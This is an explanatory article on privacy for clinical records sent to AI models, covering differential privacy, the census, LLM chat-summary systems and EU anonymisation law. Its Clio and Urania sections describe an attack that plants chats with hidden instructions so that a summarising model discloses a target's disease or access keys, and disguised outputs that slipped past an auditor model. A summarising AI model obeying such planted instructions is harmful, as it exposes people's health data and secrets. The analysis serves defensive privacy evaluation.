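If a clinic splits a total budget of 1 equally across a note's ten yes-or-no facts, each fact gets 0.1 and is sent correctly 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With a total budget of 10, each fact is correct 73% of the time, and all ten are correct in about 4% of prompts. At that budget, an attacker could go from 10% belief to near certainty without violating the guarantee.

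According to *SharedRequest* (2026), early attempts to get round this turned each word into a list of numbers, added noise, and replaced the word with one that matched the result. Later methods replace only the sensitive words, each with one from a short list of similar words. These keep the meaning better, but they leave every other word unchanged, so someone has to identify the sensitive words correctly. *SharedRequest* concludes that such methods generally struggle to balance usefulness and privacy. The rewriting tests on real interviews had the same problem.

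*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It adds noise to individual characters in e-mails and clinical notes, then has two LLMs try to reconstruct the original text. The LLMs recovered personal identifiers about as rarely as random words, and ordinary words much more often, probably because a model can guess "appointment" from a garbled spelling but cannot guess a patient number. This makes the method a promising way to mask names without first having to find them.

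It is weaker evidence that a whole note can be private. The beekeeping and the chapel roof are described in ordinary words, which the model would probably restore. The guarantee also covers one character at a time, so the privacy budget is six times the stated ε for a six-letter surname and 1,000 times for a 1,000-character note.

The loss in answer quality also depends on the question. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that the value of sensitive details varies greatly with context. A model can explain how an inhaler works without any facts about Ruth, so the clinic can leave them out of that question.

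### Facts about groups, and people with many records

Differential privacy hides what one record adds but leaves facts about groups visible, so it would not have protected Rick, the smoker in the cancer study, from a higher insurance premium. It may also fail to protect a company's trade secrets. Noise that hides one customer's purchases barely changes total sales, a figure the company may want to keep from the provider.

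The guarantee also weakens for groups of related records. If five members of a family share an inherited disease, a method with ε = 1 for each person guarantees only ε = 5 for the family as a group.

A more common problem is that one person has many rows. In *event-level* privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in a single event, such as one appointment, while in *user-level* privacy they differ in everything one person contributed. NIST's draft describes a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. Event-level privacy would hide whether that customer bought 610 or 611, but not whether they bought hundreds. If the clinic protected each appointment at ε = 0.5 and Ruth had 40 appointments, her user-level ε would be 20.

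The usual remedy is to cap the number of rows per person, for instance by keeping ten random appointments for each patient, and to increase the noise to match. Organisations often choose something weaker. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, an article on real deployments, describes a release that protected single actions, with noise set so that 99% of users also had a stated guarantee for everything they had done. The most active 1% had less protection. The article also notes that Google's Community Mobility Reports, which tracked visits to places during the pandemic, only protected activity within a set period. If that period is a day, a person's movements on any one day are protected, but a regular Tuesday trip to a clinic is less protected.

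### Choosing ε

No value of ε is right for every use. In its draft, NIST described ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. It noted that many deployments used values up to 20, but warned that values near 20 do not always give meaningful protection. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that they knew of no data protection authority that had set values for ε.

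The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) said privacy budgets typically range from 0.001 to 20 and should ideally be 4 or less. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) reports that Google's researchers sort budgets into three tiers (up to 1, up to 10 and above 10) and mainly recommend the middle one.

*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that large privacy budgets provide no real guarantee, and that organisations using them should test their data against attacks instead of just announcing that it is "DP-protected". It mentions uses with ε above 50. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes Dwork and colleagues' own warning that reasoning about the guarantee "becomes unsound" when ε is large.

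*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) replies that it is hard to estimate how much data leaks under any method, and that differential privacy merely makes the difficulty visible. It also argues that what counts as one person's data, and whom people have to trust, deserve more scrutiny than the exact number. The arithmetic above supports the critics, since at ε = 10 the formal limit allows near certainty. But the paper also has a point, because user-level protection at ε = 4 can easily be stronger than event-level protection at ε = 0.5, as Ruth's 40 appointments show.

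Large budgets can also protect better in practice than in theory. If an attacker starts with even odds, the theoretical limit on guessing membership correctly is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and more than 99% at ε = 7. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* cites work in which models trained at ε of 7 or more resisted the known attacks, because real attackers know much less than the definition assumes. Better attacks could still succeed against such models.

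Pathiraja and Reiter suggest that an organisation first decide how much a release may raise an attacker's odds of learning something sensitive, then convert that limit into ε. The limit can vary with what the attacker already believes. For a single count, a limit of doubling the odds gives ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. A clinic manager could discuss whether doubling the odds is acceptable much more easily than whether an ε of 0.69 is.

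Organisations can also look at the settings others chose. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced a public list of real deployments and their settings, which NIST proposed to host.

### Checking a vendor's claim

NIST wrote its guidelines partly to help organisations judge promises such as a software company's claim that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database its product protects. The draft treats ε as only the top of a pyramid whose lower layers include the unit of privacy, the correctness of the software, security and who has access to the raw data. A vendor that says only "We use differential privacy" leaves out the details the clinic needs. A useful answer would be something like "ε = 2 for everything one patient contributes in a year, with δ = 0.000001, and your own computer adds the noise".

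Even a sound method can fail when implemented in software. Computers can't represent every number exactly, and *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes how this can undo the protection from noise. Some published values can arise from one true count but not from its neighbour, so an attacker who sees such a value can rule out the neighbour. A program's running time may also depend on its input, which reveals something about the data to anyone who times it. Preempt, a tool that adds noise, had a comparable flaw in how it set its range of outputs. The draft guidelines compare writing such software to writing cryptography, and recommend using existing libraries.

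Outsiders can test an implementation by adding made-up records to the data and checking how well an attack detects them. If the attack succeeds more often than ε allows, the software is faulty. A lower success rate doesn't prove that the software is correct, because a weak test can miss a fault, as Brännvall and colleagues point out.

### The dispute over the 2020 census

After successfully attacking its own 2010 tables, the US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census and announced ε = 19.61 for the data that states use to redraw voting districts. Critics complained that this ε was too large to protect anyone and that the noise made the data too inaccurate.

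Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, traced how the Bureau arrived at an ε of 19.61. The Bureau had measured its Gaussian noise with a different variant of differential privacy. It then converted the results into ε separately for the records of people (17.14) and housing units (2.47), with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and added the two. Combining them before converting gives 17.44, but Terada and colleagues show that the conversion itself overstates ε by far more.

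The table concerns an attacker trying to tell which of two possible versions of one person's record went into the census. It shows the largest share of real cases that the attacker could detect at a given rate of false alarms. The last column gives the pure ε that would set the same limit as the original guarantee.

| False alarms | Limit implied by ε = 19.61 | Limit from the original guarantee | Estimate for the actual noise | Equivalent pure ε |
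|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically 100% | 70% | 49% | 4.25 |
| 5% | practically 100% | 95% | 74% | 2.94 |
| 10% | practically 100% | 96% | 84% | 3.18 |

The published number therefore makes the protection look much weaker than it is. Most experts still wouldn't call it strong, since an attacker who accepts a 1% false alarm rate might detect about half of the real cases. Such an attacker would have to know almost everything else in the data, which helps explain why the Bureau's own attack on noisy data did hardly better than guessing. The limits also don't cover figures the Bureau published without noise, such as each state's total population.

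Complaints about accuracy mainly concern small places. Noise that moves a count by 5 hardly matters for a city of 50,000, but it changes the count for a block of 20 people by a quarter. The corrections that make noisy tables look sensible add their own errors. If a block has no Asian residents and the noise gives −1, the agency has to publish 0, while a noisy +1 stays. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the average published count for such a block is 0.5, so 1,000 blocks without Asian residents would appear to have a total of about 500. If the overall total has to stay right, the agency must subtract those 500 people from counts elsewhere.

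In 2021, Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested a trial version of the census data with ε = 12.2 and found that it systematically undercounted people in racially and politically mixed precincts. The Census Bureau raised ε to 19.61 for the final release, which made the data more accurate but weakened the privacy guarantee.

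## Summaries written by a model: a test with and without a formal guarantee

An aggregate can also be a written description, such as "patients who miss reviews because their bus route closed". A language model can write one after reading every record, but it may copy a detail from a single record into the description.

AI companies have built the best-documented systems of this kind to study how people use their chatbots. The companies already hold the chats, so the new risk comes from people who read the summaries. If the clinic asked an external model to summarise its notes, it would face that risk and would also have given the notes to the provider.

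### How Clio works

Anthropic's system is called Clio in most of the research. The company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns chats into summaries:

1. A small model reads each chat and answers a question about it in a sentence, such as what task the user wants done. Its prompt asks it to leave out names and other private details, so that whatever gets through later should not point to a person.
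2. A program groups similar answers into clusters. The later steps handle only whole clusters, which should bury any detail that appears in just one chat.
3. The system drops clusters with too few chats or too few accounts. This is a minimum group size, and counting accounts stops one talkative user from filling a cluster alone.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description. Its prompt also asks it to leave out private details.
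5. Another model, the auditor, grades each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). The system removes those graded 1 or 2. A grade of 3 means that the description might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

Tamkin and colleagues thought that differential privacy and k-anonymity would be hard to apply to such rich text, so they relied on several imperfect layers and measured the result. In a sample of 5,000 chats, the auditor gave about 10% of the raw chats a score of 1 or 2. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and no final description scored below 4. The auditor judged about 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, roughly half of which contained private details the researchers had invented.

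These results are good evidence that names and addresses rarely leak by accident. However, they depend on the auditor recognising a leak, and nobody in the test was trying to cause one.

The instruction to describe a cluster without quoting from it matters a great deal. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented e-mail addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic chats. When the summaries quoted example chats, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one. Requiring at least 25 chats per cluster and applying pattern-based redaction reduced the leaks to zero, but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The redaction patterns were partly written to catch the planted strings, so they would probably catch fewer real details expressed in ordinary words.

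### Planting a crowd around one person

A minimum group size protects Ruth Odell only if the other people in her group are real. Suppose she has asked a chatbot about her cough and mentioned her emphysema. A neighbour who knows her age, sex and cough wants to know her illness, and starts 49 chats about a 74-year-old woman with a cough. If the system needs 50 chats to publish a cluster and Ruth's chat joins the 49, it publishes a description of a cluster in which only her chat is real.

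Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this attack in *CLIOPATRA* on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They mixed 1,000 real chats from a public collection with one synthetic medical chat that gave a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease, and repeated the test for 100 such medical chats. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker planted chats that resembled the target's, so that Clio would group them together, and hid instructions in them to make the summarising model name the disease.

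If the target's chat is placed in another cluster, the cluster of planted chats has only 49 chats, so the system drops it. The size rule therefore helps the attacker, because a published description shows that another chat has joined the planted ones.

The attacker then searches the published descriptions for the known details and reads the disease from a matching description. If nothing matches, the attacker guesses from the known details alone. A strong LLM that used only the known details for every target was right for 22% of them. The table shows how often the whole attack succeeded when different families of models ran Clio.

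| Models running Clio | Target's chat joined the planted ones | Disease found by a text search | Disease found by an LLM reading the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 44% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 37% | 42% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 65%, but figures in its tables reach 71% and 81%. The 65% probably comes from a more cautious version of the attack, in which the attacker answers only when a description matches, instead of guessing. With the Qwen models, the cautious attacker answered for 65 of the 100 targets, and about 98% of those answers were correct.

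The cautious attack is also the better measure of harm. With the Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts, the overall success rate of 34% isn't far above guessing. When Annamalai and colleagues gave the guessing LLM worked examples, it reached 36% by itself, while the attack reached 44%. But the cautious attacker answered for 17 targets and was right about all of them, which guessing from one symptom could not achieve.

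The attack works because the first step leaves in too much private information. With the Claude models, the one-sentence answers still contained the disease in 49% of the chats and the gender in 53%. Clio's prompts mention names, locations and phone numbers but not diseases, so the models arguably did as instructed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Tamkin and colleagues claimed a much broader kind of privacy. Annamalai and colleagues also attacked 100 coding chats containing secret access keys and recovered 56 of the keys. Those chats asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which made it easier to extract.

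### More chats, and an auditor that found nothing

Anthropic runs Clio on far more than 1,000 chats. More chats produce more clusters, which makes the target's chat more likely to end up in a different one. Annamalai and colleagues measured this with an attacker who knew five symptoms. With the Claude models, the cautious attacker could name the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. At 100,000 chats, all of the attacker's answers were still correct, compared with 53% of guesses made from the same details.

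Two targets in 100 is a small number to generalise from, but it shows that the attack is rarer in a large dataset but still possible. The attacker also has to know the minimum cluster size. Planting 1,000 chats gets round that requirement, but the summarising model reads only 50 chats from the cluster, so the target's would be among them about 5% of the time.

Across the four families of models, the attack on 1,000 chats produced 163 descriptions that gave away the target's disease. The auditor flagged none of them with a grade of 1 or 2, and it gave more than half a 5. A stronger auditing model also flagged none.

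The auditor may have been right by its own scale, since thousands of people fit "a 74-year-old woman with a cough and emphysema" and a stranger couldn't identify Ruth from that description. But the neighbour already knows about Ruth and needs only the diagnosis, so this is attribute disclosure, not identity disclosure. The auditor also receives only the description, so it can't detect that 49 of the 50 chats came from one person.

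Clio's reviewers see only the descriptions, not the 49 chats themselves, which might look suspicious to a human. Annamalai and colleagues therefore built a version of the attack whose descriptions looked like an unrelated, harmless topic. Most of these descriptions no longer mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms. The cautious attacker was still right every time it answered, and with the Claude models it answered for 25% of targets, compared with 26% before.

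### The same attack on Urania

Google's Urania does a similar job to Clio with differential privacy, which limits how much any one chat can change the odds of any output. Liu and colleagues replaced each step at which a single chat could have a large effect:

- The clustering program adds noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters.
- The system adds noise to each cluster's size before it drops the small ones.
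- An LLM picks up to five words for each chat from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the number of chats that received each word.
- Another LLM writes the description from the most common words and never sees a chat.

The guarantee doesn't depend on a model following its instructions. A planted chat can influence only its own five words and can't make the system give more weight to Ruth's. Even if a planted instruction reached the final step, the LLM at that step would have no private text to reveal.

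Annamalai and colleagues ran the cautious attack on a simplified Urania. The table shows the share of the attacker's answers that were right.

| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

Kairouz is an author of both Urania and the attack, so the comparison's set-up deserves a closer look. It was hard on Urania because the word list included every disease the attacker was looking for. A list without diseases would have left nothing to find. But the set-up may also have favoured Urania, because the simplified version described clusters of any size. The attacker therefore also saw clusters that the target had never joined, with diseases that came from noise.

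### Why ε = 25 protected anyone

The formal limit at ε = 25 is so loose that it guarantees almost no protection, but about half or more of the attacker's answers were still wrong.

Part of the explanation is that the limit covers everything a chat can affect, including the position of the clusters and all five of its words, while this attacker looks at only one word. If half the budget goes to the word counts and each chat can add to five of them, as in Liu and colleagues' design, Ruth's chat can shift the odds about any one word by a factor of at most e^2.5, or about 12.

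The noise on each count is small, but there are many diseases on the list. Under the same assumptions, a disease that nobody mentioned gets a noisy count of 1 or more about 7.6% of the time. With 46 other diseases, we would expect three or four false ones alongside Ruth's real one. At ε = 50 the expected number of false diseases falls to about 0.3, so the attacker can usually trust the diseases in the description. The results roughly follow this pattern.

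This attacker also knew far less than the worst-case limit allows for and saw only the top words. An attack designed for Urania could do better, perhaps by combining several words or releases, so the ε = 25 column shows how one attack performed and is not a guarantee.

### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues compared the topics in Urania's summaries with those from a simplified Clio. The table shows the combined budget for clustering, word counts, cluster sizes and building the word list.

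| Total ε | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 over the same range of budgets. Most of the damage came from the clustering, which placed many centres far from any chats. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappeared, but rare ones seem most likely. An LLM judge preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it gave both kinds an average score below 1.4 out of 5.

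A small ε is practical with far more data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million chats in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. It reports a total ε of at most 0.04 and still describes about 800 clusters.

Random sampling helps explain how ε could be so low. If a system analyses each chat with a probability of 1 in 1,000, an ε of 3.7 for the sampled chats becomes about 0.04 for any chat that could have been sampled, because that chat was probably left out. This works only if nobody outside knows which chats the system picked.

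Urania's guarantee covers each chat separately, so someone with 50 chats in the data would have an ε of up to 2. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) fixes this by adding up everything one user contributed and capping the total before adding noise. Its system also counts only topics that the analyst listed in advance, which makes the results comparable from month to month but means it can't find topics nobody thought to list.

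*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) identifies the attributes needed to answer an analyst's questions, builds categories for each, and releases a synthetic table with differential privacy. An LLM that used only this table correctly answered 63% of factual questions about a public set of chats at ε = 1, and 59% at ε = 10. With Urania's summaries, it answered 6% and 7% correctly, respectively.

The comparison favours SHIP, which was designed for such questions, while Urania was designed for open exploration. Still, the comparison suggests that much of Urania's loss comes from releasing loose descriptions instead of counts. This is a reason for the clinic to decide first on likely causes of missed appointments, such as transport, work or cost, and then count them.

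### Would anyone do this?

In 2026 Anthropic gave three outside research groups summaries of Claude chats, and in August it published the same summaries. Each study drew on about 250,000 chats from April and May. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) assumes the attacker is a competent outsider with public information and the best available AI models. Anthropic wants to prevent harms such as linking a named person to their chats or learning a sensitive fact about someone identifiable. It judges the releases against draft European criteria for anonymous data.

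Anthropic gave the summaries and this threat model to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 of Claude credits. In two weeks, the researchers identified nobody and found no violation of the threat model. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count that as a privacy harm, but plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

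The test is decent evidence about people who only read the summaries. It provides little evidence about attackers who plant chats in the data, because the testers received summaries of chats that Anthropic had already collected.

Anthropic also describes how a reader can recover a figure it has withheld. If a cluster has 100 chats, and the release shows that 70% had low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining chat must have had high frustration. In statistical tables, complementary suppression is meant to prevent this kind of subtraction. Anthropic treats the recovery as a harm only if it discloses something about an identifiable person, which is reasonable for frustration but less so for a diagnosis. Larger clusters wouldn't prevent it, since one chat can be left over from 1,000 as easily as from 100.

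Anthropic considers planting chats possible but the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces a study's time window only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers would ask. The planted chats would also have to be picked in random sampling, cluster together, and get past automated and human review.

Sampling looks like the strongest of these obstacles. If a study took one chat in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and Ruth's chat would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being there, however many the attacker planted. An organisation that summarises all its records has no such protection. If the clinic had a model summarise every message from its public feedback form, a neighbour could plant 49 in an afternoon.

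The other obstacles are weaker. The auditor missed all 163 leaks, and the disguised descriptions were designed to get past human reviewers. Anthropic says it treats no part of its method as secret, yet the argument about timing depends on keeping each study's question and window secret until the study ends.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn both in advance. Anthropic considered an outsider who plants chats and a researcher who designs a malicious study, but not the two working together. Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attacker might need millions of chats, but point to Anthropic's reports of malicious users who generate traffic in bulk. They argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most practical one.

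Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, takes a position between the two in *Research highlight*, written when the attack first appeared. He thinks Clio may not have needed differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly, probably had good internal security, and analysed only a sample. But he objects that the original privacy analysis relied on none of this and presented the design as safe in itself. He argues that privacy claims should meet the same standard as a new encryption method, which nobody would take seriously without an analysis and a description of the attacker it should withstand.

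That seems right, and Anthropic's appendix partly meets it. However, the first of Desfontaines's reasons no longer holds for the studies whose summaries Anthropic has published, so Anthropic's case now depends more on the sampling. Anthropic could strengthen it by estimating the chance that any one chat enters a study.

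## What the law counts as anonymous

Anthropic judged its published summaries against draft European criteria for anonymous data. Such criteria determine which rules apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs *personal data*, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and doesn't apply to anonymous data. US health-privacy rules make a similar distinction. If the clinic's records count as anonymous, it can send them to an external model with far fewer obligations.

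### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) how the EU's Court of Justice applies this test. For data to count as anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, but it doesn't have to be zero. It may be insignificant because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, money and work, or is forbidden by law.

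The EDPB reads "means" broadly. A business partner that couldn't carry out an attack itself could still hire someone who can. Possible attackers include neighbours, rogue employees, investigative journalists, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals. The EDPB lets an organisation assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence otherwise, such as earlier break-ins at similar organisations. It also cautions against arguing that nobody would want to identify a patient, because motives change and people sometimes identify somebody by accident.

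The argument that identifying people would take disproportionate effort is also getting weaker. According to the guidelines, AI agents are expected to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and the agents that Lermen and colleagues tested were already cheap.

### EDPS v SRB

The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, as the Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the SRB could turn the codes back into names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would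 receive their comments.

The Court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. But the Court rejected the SRB's main argument, that it owed people no notice if Deloitte couldn't identify them. The Court reasoned that the duty to name recipients arises when an organisation collects the data, so the test is whether the data was personal for the SRB at that time, which it was.

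If the clinic gave its masked records to an independent researcher without the key, the row for P-2207 might therefore be anonymous data for the researcher but personal data for the clinic. The clinic would still have to tell Ruth Odell who receives her data. The EDPB treats the rows as personal data for the researcher too if the researcher is likely to pass them to someone who may be able to recognise her.

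### When the provider works for the clinic

Unlike that researcher, an AI provider on business terms is usually what the GDPR calls a *processor*, a company that processes data on another organisation's behalf. Under paragraph 15 of the guidelines, whether data is personal in a processor's hands depends on whether it is personal for the organisation giving the instructions. The guidelines give the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. By contrast, when a hospital sends records to a research institute with its own aims, the answer depends on whether the institute itself can identify patients.

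So if the clinic asks an external model why P-2207 misses appointments, her row is personal data on the provider's servers even if nobody there could work out who she is. The provider has to secure it, report breaches to the clinic and follow the rules on sending data outside the EU. The EDPB reasons that organisations could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. Totals over large groups can fall outside these rules because they may not relate to any individual.

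The clinic might also ask the provider to promise never to re-identify anyone. Under paragraph 34, such a ban is not equivalent to a prohibition by law. The parties can revise or ignore a contract, so contractual terms should only supplement technical measures. That seems right, since the contract would not bind an intruder.

### The three criteria

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation update a 2014 opinion and keep its three-part structure. If data passes all three criteria, the organisation can safely treat it as anonymous. The wording of the second criterion comes from Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*.

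| Criterion | The data passes if | How the clinic's data could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | no combination of values belongs to only one person | Only one row has Ruth's birth year and visit dates |
| No Linkage | nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset | A hospital's admissions list has the same dates |
| No Inference | nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person from it | Two totals show that Ruth missed seven appointments |

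The first criterion is hard for detailed records to meet. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* describes an example from the guidelines in which five patients' records list sex, birth date, postcode and diagnosis, and all five rows are unique. A row listing years of visits would almost always fail this criterion.

No criterion is enough on its own. Read literally, No Record Isolation fails the three men in the k-anonymous file of five patients, because their diagnoses differ, and passes the two women, who share a diagnosis. Yet the women are the ones whose diagnosis anyone can read off. Their rows fail No Inference, because the guidelines warn about groups in which nearly every matching record has the same value.

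Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous. The organisation has to work out whether the failure lets anyone distinguish a person from others and treat them differently. An attacker who guesses one employee's salary correctly but can't tell which guess was right has not broken the third criterion. By that standard, the cautious attacker on Clio did break it, because the attacker's answers were almost always correct.

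The guidelines also count a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Otherwise, the organisation must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the parts separately. For example, a file of 4,000 patients is not anonymous if it exposes even one of them.

### Two ways to run the test

Under the *simplified approach*, the clinic asks whether anyone with any plausible information could re-identify a patient, so it may protect data that the law already counts as anonymous. Under the *contextual approach*, it lists who could get the data and what each of them knows. This follows the legal standard more closely, but the clinic may miss an attacker and wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous.

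One example in the guidelines concerns a research institute with a table of patients' sex, birth year, shortened postcode and diagnosis. Anyone who knew the first three details about a patient, and knew that the patient was in the table, could learn the diagnosis. The institute accepts that the table might leak, for instance to hackers, but rules out patients' friends and relatives as attackers because it considers a leak extremely unlikely to reach them.

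The same reasoning would be weaker for the clinic, because its staff and former staff live among its patients, and Ruth's neighbours read its annual report.

### Aggregates, and results with and without one person

Totals and averages are not automatically exempt. According to the EDPB, aggregates that seem to be only about groups relate to an individual if some technique could extract information about that individual from them. In one example, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers, who make up one team, earn €480,000 together, so the sixth earns €70,000. In other examples, a person's membership of a rowing club is inferred from data about the club, and a manager learns that every team member was critical because nobody scored the company above 3 in a staff survey.

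The third criterion must distinguish such cases from general knowledge, which was the problem in the example of Rick's insurance premium. Ideally, the organisation traces how someone would reach the conclusion. If it can't, it can produce the release twice, once from the full data and once without the person's record, and check whether the conclusion follows from both.

Suppose the clinic checks its results by leaving out Ruth's record. The finding that smokers miss twice as many follow-ups stays the same, so it passes. The two lung-list totals, 531 and 524, fail because they reveal her seven missed appointments only when the first total includes her record, and without it both are 524.

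Differential privacy rests on the same comparison, but the guidelines ask for much less:

- The clinic checks particular conclusions on the data it actually has. Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset and every result.
- The guidelines ask whether a release would leave an attacker with a "significantly different" belief, without giving a number. Differential privacy sets the limit with ε.
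- An exact count of 57 emphysema patients can't satisfy differential privacy at any ε, because without Ruth the count would be 56. It can pass the guidelines' test if nobody who sees it knows enough about the other 56.

A release with a small ε should pass the guidelines' comparison easily, since it limits how much anyone's belief can change. At ε = 10 the limit is too loose to show that the release passes, so the clinic would need other evidence that it is safe.

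### Where the European rules stand

The guidelines are a draft. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026 and could change the wording before it adopts a final version.

The definition of personal data has also been in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under one proposed change to the GDPR, information would not have been personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. A provider holding pseudonymised rows might have cited this to argue that the rows were not personal data in its hands.

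In a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the proposed definition because it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and go beyond the Court's rulings, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes* (2026). Ten days later, a compromise text from the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, dropped the definition, as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported. A further text of 21 May also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which reported in June that the proposal was still before the Council. Until the Council and the European Parliament both adopt a change, the existing definition applies, as the Court interpreted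 it in *EDPS v SRB*.

### Italy's fine on IQVIA

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied the existing definition in September 2026, when it fined the Italian arm of the health-data company IQVIA €7 million. IQVIA had built a database covering about a million patients of 800 family doctors and maintained that the data was anonymous.

*Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrangement from the text of the decision. IQVIA paid for the doctors' subscriptions to the practice software they all used. In return, an add-on that IQVIA had commissioned copied patient records from the software and sent them to the company. IQVIA first put the records in a temporary database. Every six months, it sent an extract to a scientific society of family doctors and loaded the rest into its main database after further privacy measures. It used the main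 database for studies that drug companies requested, and gave them only aggregated reports.

The Garante objected to the rows behind the reports. Each patient had a fixed code, so anyone with the database could follow one person for years. The rows also held birth year, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, tests, vaccinations and location data. According to the EDPB's summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the Garante found that this combination made it possible to single patients out and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means. The finding did not depend on anyone having done so.

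The masking had also failed in a simpler way, because the database held directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients and health data on about 3,080 of them. The identifying information included names, tax codes, addresses and contact details, according to imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026).

Most of the other violations followed from the data counting as personal. IQVIA had no suitable legal basis for using it, had not properly informed the patients and had not assessed the risks in advance. Its security was inadequate, and it had set no retention period, so some records went back to 2001. The Garante held IQVIA responsible from the moment the data left the doctors, and gave it 120 days to comply if it wants to continue. The doctors can instead anonymise the data themselves before sending it.

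The Garante reduced the fine because the doctors had stopped sending data in 2023 and the company had cooperated. IQVIA reserves the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

IQVIA ran its own database for its own studies, so the case doesn't show how a regulator would treat an AI provider that works on a clinic's instructions. It is more useful as a warning about pseudonyms. The clinic wants codes such as P-2207 so the model can follow a patient over time, and the Garante relied on that same ability in its decision.

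### The two US routes

In the United States, the HIPAA rules give doctors, hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify records. One is Safe Harbor, a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier to remove. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) says that the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and that all ages above 89 go into one category, "90 or older". The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone, so a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare disease can't rely on the checklist alone.

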